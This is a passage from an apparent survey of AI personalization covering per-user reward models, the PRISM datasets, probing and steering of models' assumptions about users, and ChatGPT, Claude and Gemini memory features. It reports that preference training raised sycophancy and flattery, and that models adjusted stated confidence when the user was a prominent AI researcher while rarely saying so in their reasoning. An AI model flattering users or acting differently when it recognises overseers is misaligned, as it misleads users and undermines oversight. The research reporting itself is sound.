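Suppose, for example, that 100 people like formal answers and 100 like casual ones, and each person picks the favoured style nine times out of ten. A model trained only on the first group would score the formal answer 2.2 higher, and one trained only on the second would score it 2.2 lower. In the pooled data, the formal answer wins 90 + 10 = 100 of 200 comparisons, so a shared model gives both answers the same score. It predicts each person's choice no better than a coin toss, while separate models would be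 right 90 per cent of the time. A language model trained on the shared scores gets no extra reward for either style, and whichever it uses, half its users will prefer the other.

Suppose 140 people prefer formal answers and 60 prefer casual ones, and each person makes one comparison, choosing their preferred style 90% of the time. The formal answer is then expected to win 126 + 6 = 132 of the 200 comparisons. The shared reward model scores it 0.66 higher, and training pushes the language model towards formality for everyone, including the 60 who prefer casual answers. More comparisons from the same people would not help, because the model's input still wouldn't identify the person choosing.

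Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, tested an extreme case with artificial data in which half the users wanted to hear about cats and half about dogs. A reward model shared by all users predicted 44 per cent of choices correctly, about the same as guessing. Models that also received three of the user's earlier choices were right nearly every time.

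### The PRISM dataset

Real people rarely divide so neatly, and most early collections of human feedback did not record who had made which choice. To fill this gap, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through a website for paid research participants in late 2023. The British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly matched the census by age, sex and ethnicity.

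Participants first answered a survey about their background and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Most then had six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model that had scored highest. In all, participants rated 68,371 answers from 21 models.

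Participants largely agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about whether it should reflect their own values, with widely spread ratings that averaged 54. No model was the first choice of a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model came first in 45 per cent of the opening rounds in which it appeared, compared with about 25 per cent expected by chance.

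That figure overstates the differences in taste, because participants wrote their own messages and a model may have answered some messages better than others. But Kirk and colleagues also compared people who had asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, and their ratings still differed.

PRISM's six conversations per person provide few comparisons for modelling individuals. Participants also rarely judged the same answers, so it is hard to tell whether two people's judgements differ because of the people or because of the answers they saw.

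### A vector for each user

One way to personalize a reward model is to give it a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the user, much as matrix factorization represents a Netflix customer. Variational Preference Learning uses a neural network to convert a few of the user's past choices into such a vector, which the reward model takes as input along with each answer, so a new user can start with as few as three comparisons.

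*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* instead trains the users' vectors together with the language model. It scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original, and uses these scores in the Bradley–Terry formula in place of those from a separate reward model. Users whose choices were not in the training data get a generic vector, so the method cannot adapt to them until a developer trains it on their choices.

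### A weighted mix of shared reward functions

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, describe each user by a few weights:

personal reward = λ₁ × φ₁ + λ₂ × φ₂ + …

Each φ is a reward function that everyone shares, and each person has their own λs. This is the same sum as Keeney and Raiffa's, except that the program learns the attributes from many people's choices instead of taking them from a decision-maker.

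Suppose φ₁ measures formality and φ₂ measures detail, and answer A scores 0.6 higher than answer B on formality but 0.8 lower on detail. For a user with weights of 2 and 0.5, A's advantage is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which gives a 69 per cent probability that the user will choose A. For a user with weights of 0.5 and 2, the difference is 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3 and the probability is 21 per cent. Once the program has learned the functions, it needs to find only these few weights for each new user.

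A new user of the system, PReF, compares 10 to 20 pairs of answers. Each time, PReF picks the pair whose result it can predict least reliably from its current estimate of the user's weights. Fifteen pairs chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tried PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer first compared 15 pairs of answers so that the system could estimate their weights. They then compared 15 more pairs, each containing an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of it adapted to them. They chose the adapted version 67 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. This is one of the few tests with real users, but it does not show that fitting answers to each person caused the preference, because the adapted answers may have had qualities that nearly everyone likes. Testing this would have required showing some volunteers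 answers adapted to somebody else.

Other personalized reward models describe users differently. *PAL* (2024) represents each user by an ideal point built from a few shared prototypes, and assigns new users a weighted average of those prototypes. Lee and colleagues represent a user as a range of possible tastes, which is wider when the user's choices are less consistent, and their system gives less weight to uncertain estimates.

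With about four comparisons from each new PRISM user, the mix in *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) predicted 71 per cent of choices, against 61 per cent for a shared model. The ten-point gain is not reliable, because a data-preparation bug in the published code affected these accuracies, according to correspondence reported by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026).

### A written summary of the user

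Nam and colleagues represent the user in words. In their PLUS system, one language model reads about three of a person's past exchanges and writes a short summary of their preferences, which the reward model reads before it scores an answer. The two models train together, and the summarizer gets a higher reward when its summary helps the reward model predict the person's choices. In the test with cats and dogs, an untrained summarizer sometimes wrote that a user liked short, factual answers but did not mention the animal. After training, it wrote that the user was interested in cats.

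A person can read and correct such a summary, a property Judy Kay called scrutability. Reading and correcting a vector or a set of weights is hardly possible.

On PRISM the researchers compared PLUS with several alternatives. The figures are the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly:

| What the reward model knew about the user | Users in the training data | New users |
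|---|---|---|
| Nothing (shared model) | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| A learned vector | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| Past exchanges, unsummarized | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| A written summary | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| The user's own survey ratings | 62.6 | 62.3 |

The summary raised scores by three points for people whose earlier choices were in the training data and lowered them by three for newcomers, the group it was meant to help. With about 1,000 test comparisons, each figure could be off by three points either way, so neither difference is reliable. Some summaries were also too general to distinguish one person from another, such as one that recorded a preference for a balance between detail and brevity.

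Nam and colleagues report a better result for GPT-4o. When it had the summary, its answers beat its ordinary ones in 72 per cent of comparisons. But the judge was another reward model, the one in the table's last row, which predicted only about 62 per cent of real people's choices.

### Whether the gains are personal

A personal reward model can outperform a shared one without capturing anything useful about the individual, for instance because it was better trained. To check for this, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a part specific to that user, so that they could delete the specific part and see what changed.

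On Community Alignment, a larger collection of feedback from five countries, the complete model predicted choices about three points better than the reward model it started from, but it did just as well without the personal parts. On both this dataset and PRISM, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a reward fitted to somebody else. For new users, the researchers tried 5 to 50 comparisons. With five, predictions were about one point worse than with the common part alone, and with fifty there was no difference.

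A method that could not detect personal tastes would give the same result, so they also tested theirs on artificial users with opposite preferences. A shared model got 52 per cent of these users' choices right, while models fitted to each user got 91 per cent. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method can therefore find strong personal tastes, but it may miss tastes that are weaker or take a different form.

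The largest test with real people points the same way. In September 2025, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants. Each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. All were versions of Meta's open Llama models:

| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Average rating compared with the original (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
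| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with a vector for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Given a written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three-quarters of the gain in ratings came from training on the pooled choices of a varied group, and the personal vector added the remaining 1.5 points or so. The trained models also wrote more, and people tend to choose longer answers. After adjustment for length, the personal model kept a clear advantage over the original, while the pooled model lost much more of its advantage. So the vectors probably captured a little about individuals. The written description did badly mainly because it led to shorter answers, and Kirk and colleagues expect such prompts to work better with stronger models.

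The gain may be small because a pooled model already adapts to the question. If people who ask about code mostly want short answers and people who ask about grief want gentle ones, the model can learn both preferences without knowing who is asking. Another possible reason is that PRISM limited answers to about 50 words, which gave people little chance to differ over length or depth.

The *PRISM-X* results also cast doubt on the many studies that rely on simulated users. When GPT-4o played each participant after reading their real conversations, it picked the person's favourite model 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in nearly the right order, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting an individual's preferences.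 Predicting people's reactions is difficult even with real ratings to learn from. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on people's ratings of personalized answers reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with such ratings.

### How far an assistant should adapt

One argument for fitting models to individual users is that a shared model also reflects somebody's values, usually those of whoever supplied the most feedback. Kirk and colleagues simulated this in their 2024 paper by letting different groups of Americans choose one model for everybody. Non-white participants were worse off when 100 white participants chose than when a representative 100 did. On questions such as abortion, where people disagree about values as well as facts, it is hard to justify letting one group's taste decide how an assistant talks to everyone else.

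The case against personalized reward models comes partly from the same researchers. In *PRISM-X*, training on people's preferences raised the models' sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale, and their tendency to act like a friend by slightly more. Participants rewarded both traits. Flattery also built up within a conversation, since more flattering answers tended to bring more flattering replies from users, and vice versa. Kirk and colleagues fear that over months such assistants could make people emotionally dependent, less used to disagreement and less exposed to other points of view. Their experiment lasted under an hour, so it cannot show whether this happens.

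These effects came from training on momentary approval, and the model trained on everyone's ratings showed them too. Avoiding personalization would therefore not prevent flattery. But personalization could make flattery more effective by using the compliments that work best on each person.

Another worry is that personalization could erode shared standards. In an example from Nam and colleagues, a user asked GPT-4o for the most offensive thing possible. The model declined both with and without a summary of the user, but with the summary it began, "Given your preferences, I'll refrain from stating anything offensive." That wording made the refusal appear to depend on the user's tastes, leaving open whether someone with different tastes would have been refused.

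Proposals for limits differ in who sets them. Nam and colleagues favour letting users read and edit the summary and remove things from it, and they advise developers to strip out sensitive information before training. Participants in *PRISM-X* showed a similar preference, rating methods that learn from what people deliberately tell the system at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that infer things from chat history, demographics or psychological traits at 53. User control protects people from unwanted adaptation, but it does not stop a system from flattering users who enjoy it.

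The PRISM researchers ask whether some preferences should count at all. A preference may work against other people's interests or against the person's own, as when someone wants a human-like companion despite evidence of harm. Discounting preferences that work against others is easier to defend, because protecting users from their own preferences requires a developer to decide that it understands their interests better than they do. In the later study, the researchers propose judging assistants by how well they serve people over the long term. That would avoid overruling anyone's stated wishes, but it needs experiments lasting months, and Netflix's difficulty in detecting small changes in cancellations suggests that these experiments would also have to be large.

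The additive formula would allow a compromise in which the weights on style vary from person to person but the weight on accuracy is the same for everyone. This is difficult because learned reward functions come without labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked a language model to name the functions they had learned, it found recognizable ones such as formal versus informal, but the feedback came from simulated users whom the researchers had given such preferences. With real feedback, one function might combine accuracy with a confident tone, and a user who dislikes the tone would then also get less accurate answers.

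## What language models infer about users from their wording

Unlike a reward model fitted to one person, an ordinary language model may adapt to its user without training on that person's choices, because it can infer a good deal from what they write.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, and knowing something about the writer makes this easier. A text that begins "After school my mum" probably comes from a child, and a model that uses this clue will predict the rest better than one that ignores it. Developers don't have to program it to keep track of age. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 accurately inferred demographic facts about essay writers from their text alone.

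*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a language model's user model as the inferences the model makes about the user during their interaction. In one of its tests, a user says they like lifting heavy weights, and the model has to fill in that person's gender on a form. These inferences don't meet Wahlster and Kobsa's definition of a user model, which required explicit assumptions, because no file lists them. No designer chose which facts about people they should cover, and the model makes them anew in each conversation unless the assistant stores text about the user.

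### Reading and changing an inference

Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. In the smallest version of Llama 3.1, each list has 4,096 numbers. If the lists differ systematically between users with and without a degree, a simple classifier called a linear probe can learn to tell the two groups apart. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. To train it, researchers run the language model on conversations with users whose education they know, then look for probe weights that give the right answers, leaving the language model unchanged.

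Suppose a conversation produces only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights for "has a degree" are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives 1.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8. The logistic function, which Bradley and Terry used for choices between two options, converts this total into a 69 per cent probability that the user has a degree.

Researchers can also use the weights to steer the model, by adding a multiple of them to the activations partway through the computation and letting the model finish its answer. If the multiple is −2, the activations become 0.8, −1.4 and 1.3, the total falls to −0.32 and the probability to 42 per cent. This drop follows from the arithmetic alone, so the test of steering is whether the answer changes too, for example whether the model now explains a tax form in simpler words.

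### A dashboard for the chatbot's assumptions

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues used both techniques to build a dashboard for Llama-2-Chat, an open model. It displayed the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation, and the user could change them. To train the probes, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with known attributes, producing between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. The probes identified the attribute correctly in 94 to 98 per cent of cases.

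Changing the model's assumptions about a user changed its answers. When one participant asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, setting the dashboard to low socioeconomic status shortened the itinerary to eight days. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites the same work as evidence that models give longer and more detailed answers to users they take to be men than to users they take to be women.

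The 19 participants generally liked seeing the assumptions. The dashboard helped them notice biased answers and gave them a stronger sense of control. However, it was visible throughout the study, whereas most students who used Czarkowski and Kay's Tutor never looked at how it adapted to them. Unlike Kay's um, the dashboard showed assumptions without the evidence for them.

Monteiro (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a system could draw from their own past conversations. The users were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or was used in a way they did not expect. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and other companies using the inferences than with the chatbot's own company doing so.

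The accuracy of the dashboard's probes is weaker evidence than it looks. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained an ordinary classifier on the same conversations using only counts of words and short strings of letters. It involved no language model at all, yet it did about as well. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Attribute | Always choosing the commonest group | Probe on the model's activations | Word counts only |
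|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 | 98 | 98 |
| Gender | 50 | 94 | 92 |
| Education | 33 | 96 | 97 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33 | 97 | 96 |

This happened because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations to reveal the attribute. The writing style of the model playing the user was also part of the clue. When Garg trained the word counter on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 per cent. The probes' scores therefore cannot establish that Llama had a user model, although they do not rule it out. The changed answers are separate evidence, which Garg's analysis does not affect.

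### When hobbies contradict what the user said

The role-played conversations conveyed users' attributes mostly through hints that were stereotyped, in the everyday sense of the word, so they could not show how a model treats such hints when the user has said something different. Neplenbroek and colleagues therefore built 14,000 conversations from templates. The simulated user began some conversations by stating an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and others with only a greeting. Six rounds of questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits followed. The items in these questions were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotyped, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. The researchers ran the conversations on three small open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2.

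They trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for those that gave no information. This avoids the weakness that Garg found. A program that only counted words in the introductions would have learned nothing about miso soup, so if a probe reads "Asian" from a mention of the soup, that link must come from the language model.

When users said nothing about themselves, stereotyped topics changed the probes' readings considerably. At the end of conversations full of stereotypically Asian items, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 per cent of cases, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent. Gemma's figures need some caution because its readings became more random over the course of even neutral conversations.

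When asked "What is my race?" and similar questions, none of the models named the stereotyped group more than 2 per cent of the time, but these assumptions appeared in other answers. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", with Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity reduced the effect but did not always remove it. In Gemma, for white and non-binary users and for anyone with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56 to 74 per cent of conversations and the stated one in 24 to 39 per cent. In Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender up to 39 per cent of the time. Grundy could trace an assumption to its source and correct it when a reader objected, but a language model keeps no record of which facts came from the user.

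The researchers then tried to steer the models back to the group the user had named by adding the probe's weights for that group. With this change, the models gave the group the highest probability in more than 77 per cent of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. They also mentioned the group more often. When the steering was too strong, they answered with only the group's name.

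For users who had not stated an identity, steering the model towards "no information" mostly failed, and its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. This is a serious limitation, since most people don't tell a chatbot their race or income. The method can replace one assumption with another, but it cannot reliably make the model stop assuming. Even the successful version has a drawback, because someone who mentions being a woman may not want advice about clothes design to keep mentioning her gender.

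### What happens in real conversations

Few people spend six rounds of conversation on hobbies that all point to the same group. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the inquiry with real conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment, whose participants had reported details about themselves, and found much weaker results. When asked to guess seven attributes of each PRISM participant, Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, did better than always guessing the most common answer for only two, gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models beat simple baselines in some layers, but their accuracy was low.

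They also added a question to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to request for a particular job. Recommended salaries differed between demographic groups by at most $571, but individual conversations could change them by as much as $20,000. The subject of the conversation mattered most. People who had discussed luxury travel got higher recommendations, and people who had discussed budgets or looking for work got lower ones.

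Topics can still produce differences between groups. Younger people talk more about looking for work, so the model can give them lower figures on average without inferring anyone's age, just as Netflix's system could learn patterns of taste associated with gender without knowing anyone's gender. But topics explain only part of the differences, since including them in the analysis reduced the estimated influence of the demographic attributes by about 14 per cent. Telling the model to ignore the user's characteristics worked only on political questions.

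A model that is poor at guessing who people are may still make assumptions about them, but the wrong ones. Kimi, for example, guessed "male", "18 to 34" and "native speaker" too often. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what models assume, whether or not it is true. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about the user of each conversation and took the answers as the model's assumptions. For the average conversation, all three assumed a European man with a middle income and no strong politics, who was emotionally neutral and meant no harm. The models were confident only that he meant no harm. This default user resembles Rich's ANY-PERSON stereotype, except that nobody wrote it. The conversations in the sample probably also shaped it.

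Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on prompts that opened with an artificial cue, either a statement or a stereotyped hint about the user, and tested them on natural conversations. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of a perfect 1 on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. A dashboard whose probes were trained only on role-played users may therefore mislead its real users.

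### Profiles that pull answers towards the average

A developer can give the model a demographic profile of the user instead of leaving it to infer one. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a profile helps a model represent the person or only the group. They used 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey of opinions on subjects such as politics and religion. Seven models answered 55 of its questions for each person under three conditions: with no information about the person, with a profile of details such as age, education and occupation, and with a conversation about careers or investment.

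The first measure was the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. The second was how often the model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of the person's group. Suppose a group typically answers 5 and 5 to two questions, and one member answers 8 and 3. Her distance from the group is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. If the model answers 6 and 5 for her, its distance is 1, so she counts as pulled towards the group. When the researchers used another member's answers in place of the model's, those answers were closer to the group's than the person's own about half the time.

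| Model | Agreement: no information | Agreement: profile | Agreement: conversation | Pulled towards group: profile | Pulled towards group: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
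| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |

Profiles raised agreement for five of the seven models, and all five pulled more than half of the people towards their groups. To check that this was not chance, Zhong and colleagues shuffled people among the groups 10,000 times. For these five, the pull towards people's real groups was stronger than chance on all six demographic attributes.

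Even an excellent forecaster who knew only a person's age, education and similar facts would show a strong pull toward the typical answer for people like that, because it is the safest guess. The profile did not distinguish one 45-year-old graduate from another in the same job. The pull therefore does not by itself mean that the predictions were bad. The problem arises when an assistant treats the guess as the person's own view, which is most likely to harm people who disagree with their group.

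Conversations weakened the pull toward the group average in every model, and the researchers recommend that assistants build up a history of interactions instead of using demographic labels. The table only partly supports this recommendation, because four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, agreed less with the person after a conversation than with no information at all. GPT-5 had written the conversations by playing a user with the same profile, so any personal details it invented could not be expected to match the real person's opinions. In a check on 80 real PRISM conversations, three of four models again moved away from the group average, but the check did not measure whether their answers came closer to what those people thought.

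### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe may find a user's gender in a model's activations even if it has no effect on the model's answers. Critics of probing have long raised this objection, and it seems to be right for some attributes. According to *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), socioeconomic status affected the models' behaviour, but race and gender had only internal effects. In the 2025 experiment with clashing identities, stereotypes affected the probe readings for all three models, but only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often in its answers.

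Steering is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but a strong push may produce behaviour that the model would never show with ordinary activations. Holmov and colleagues tried to make the test fairer by compressing the activations into 128 numbers. They trained the compression so that a second copy of the model, given those numbers but not the conversation, would answer questions about the user in the same way. Changing the numbers flipped 78 per cent of Llama's multiple-choice answers about the chosen attribute, while a push of the same size in a random direction flipped 13 per cent. But the targeted changes also flipped an average of 37 per cent of answers about other attributes, so changing a user's assumed gender might change the assumed income as well. These percentages are for questions about the user. For ordinary requests, such as stories and film recommendations, the paper gives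 examples but no comparable count.

Removing a signal is a more direct test of whether a model normally uses it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations that contained demographic hints with matching neutral ones in five models. The strength of a particular internal signal correlated with the change in the models' recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal for one hint could reduce that hint's influence on the recommendations, often by more than telling the model to ignore demographics did. The models' general abilities stayed largely intact. How well the researchers could remove one attribute's influence without disturbing the others depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

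An early version of Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to messages written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a method that describes activations in words without requiring researchers to choose attributes in advance. The descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as a native Russian speaker because of slight clues. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They eventually found faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. The descriptions are sometimes wrong about details, so the researchers check them by other means.

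These studies require access to a model's activations, which the public does not have for commercial assistants. Outsiders can still change what a model is told about its user and compare the answers. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this in *user awareness in frontier models* by giving Claude the names and e-mail addresses of 280 users. Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would when the user was a prominent person in AI. For one researcher at Anthropic, the drop was 5 points, and the same name lowered confidence in 22 of 24 models from several companies. The experiment tested the effect of recognized identities, not guesses from wording. It also tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals the effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned who the user was in 63 per cent of its reasoning, while the latest GPT and Claude models did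 so in less than 3 per cent.

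## Memory in ChatGPT and other assistants

The assumptions a language model makes about someone from their wording normally last only as long as the conversation. Assistant memory carries information into later conversations by saving text about the user, or looking up old chats, and giving that text to the model again. The model itself doesn't change. Loomba and Leong (2026) stress in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that an assistant that seems to remember is rereading earlier content. The saved text contains explicit assumptions that a person can read, unlike the patterns that probes look for.

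### The saved list of 2024

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. Users could ask it to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a parent mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish. When she later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. By September, free users also had the feature, and ChatGPT notified users when it saved something.

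In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, Willison found that the instructions at the start of every ChatGPT conversation described a tool called "bio" to the model. Whatever the model wrote to this tool appeared as text in the user's later conversations. Users could read these notes and delete individual ones.

Suppose, for example, that a woman asks ChatGPT in March for a quick dinner recipe and adds that she is vegetarian.

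1. The model gives her a recipe and also writes a note, "Is vegetarian."
2. The application adds the note to her list, without a link to the conversation it came from.
3. In July she asks for help planning a day out in Bristol with seven colleagues and does not mention food. The application sends the model one long text, made up of OpenAI's standing instructions, her notes and her request.
4. The model bases its answer on all of this text, so it suggests a vegetarian café for lunch.

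She may be pleased that she did not have to repeat herself. Her colleagues might have preferred a pub, though, and she cannot tell that the note affected the choice unless the answer mentions it.

Suppose instead that in March she had said a vegetarian friend was coming to dinner, and the model had mistakenly written the same note. Steps 3 and 4 would be identical, because the model would receive nothing that mentions the friend. Unlike Grundy's synopsis, the list kept no justifications for its entries. Loomba and Leong imagine a more dangerous error, in which a user with a gluten allergy asks where to buy sponge cake for a friend and the system infers that the user no longer has the allergy.

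Grush (2026) describes such a mistake in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*. He had asked a chatbot to simulate some stock-market investments and told it that this was just for fun. Almost six months later, while he was planning real investments, it told him how much one of the stocks in the simulation had risen.

### From saved notes to "dreaming"

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved list. It used the first version of a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through many conversations and writes an account of what matters about the user. A detail could now enter memory without anyone asking ChatGPT to remember it or the model writing a note at the time. Paying subscribers got the full version, and in June 2025 free users got a lighter one that covered only recent conversations.

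A much more capable version followed in June 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the saved list depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and that its notes became outdated. ChatGPT could keep recommending late-night food in Singapore to someone who had been home for weeks. According to Thurrott, a technology news site, OpenAI also acknowledged that saved notes could contradict one another. The new process revises its entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

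According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT now looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve an answer, rather than searching a user's whole history every time. Depending on the user's plan and country, it can use past chats, saved notes, files, instructions the user has written and connected apps such as Gmail. It may also use this context to word a web search, for instance by adding the user's diet to a restaurant search.

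Users can correct the text on a page called the memory summary, or say there which subjects ChatGPT should leave alone. The summary omits some of what the assistant can draw on. A "Sources" link may also appear below an answer and list the chats, notes or e-mails used for it, though OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete.

OpenAI tested the systems of 2024, 2025 and 2026 against each other. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives these results:

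| What OpenAI tested | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling relevant facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying correct as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026) reports a recall score of 41.5 per cent for 2024. The improvement since then is large, but even the latest system fails to follow a preference in nearly three tests out of ten. OpenAI designed the tests itself, and the questions in the recall test needed a remembered fact, so a system that mentioned the user's camera in every answer could do very well on it. The tests do not measure whether memory improves ordinary answers, which other researchers have studied.

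### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic gave its assistant Claude a memory in autumn 2025, first for organizations and then, as Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reports, for individual subscribers. Free users now have it too. Originally, Claude summarized a user's chats every 24 hours and received the summary at the start of each new conversation outside a project. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that, for nearly everyone, Claude now saves separate topics during a conversation instead. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can take that into account immediately.

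A drawback of the change is that deleting a chat no longer removes its information from memory. Anthropic used to remove a deleted conversation from the daily summary within a day, but the new topics are separate entries and stay in memory after the user deletes the chat they came from.

Claude is more cautious than ChatGPT about what it saves to memory. It does not save information about topics such as health, religion, politics or ethnicity unless users turn this on. It never saves immigration status, criminal history, or identity document or bank account numbers, even on request. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details without being asked. On its current help page, the company says only that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

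Google's Gemini began to draw on subscribers' past chats in February 2025 (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). A year later, Google extended the feature to free users worldwide (9to5Google, 2026, *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users*). Users can also type in facts for Gemini to save, and can let it use their Gmail, photos and search history. They can ask Gemini whether it used past chats in an answer.

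For a time Gemini's memory became harder to inspect. Grush wrote in August 2026 that an activity log had largely replaced the clean list of memories. In November Google introduced a summary that users can read, edit and delete from, much like OpenAI's. It is officially available to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that it also worked on a free account outside the country.

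### Moving memories between assistants

In March 2026 Google released a tool that imports a user's memories from other assistants into Gemini. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) explains that Google did this because starting again with an assistant that knows nothing about you can feel daunting. Companies that enter the market late have an interest in removing that obstacle.

The tool relies on copying and pasting. Gemini supplies a prompt, the user gives it to the old assistant, and the old assistant writes out what it has stored. The user pastes the result into Gemini, which saves the details. Anthropic offers the same for Claude. *Import and export your memory from Claude* includes the prompt, which instructs the old assistant to list every entry, with dates and in the user's own words where possible, and then to say whether the list is complete. The user has no other confirmation that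 it is. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

GUMS and BGP-MS required special formats for information about users, but assistants can exchange user models without an agreed format because they all read English. Netflix could not transfer a customer's latent factors this way, since the numbers are meaningless outside the program that learned them. But when a user pastes one assistant's list of memories into another, any mistakes are copied too. If the old assistant wrongly noted that someone was vegetarian, the new one receives the claim without the conversation that would disprove it.

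Users can avoid this by importing their full chat history as well. Google accepts files of up to 5 gigabytes and uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models, according to *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. People who import their full history therefore give Google their past conversations with a competitor's assistant, for a purpose most of them probably did not have in mind.

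### A user model built from the screen

An assistant's memory normally covers what people tell it, plus any files and accounts they connect. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) tried to infer much more by watching everything on a person's screen. Eric Horvitz, who had led the Lumière project almost thirty years earlier, was a co-author.

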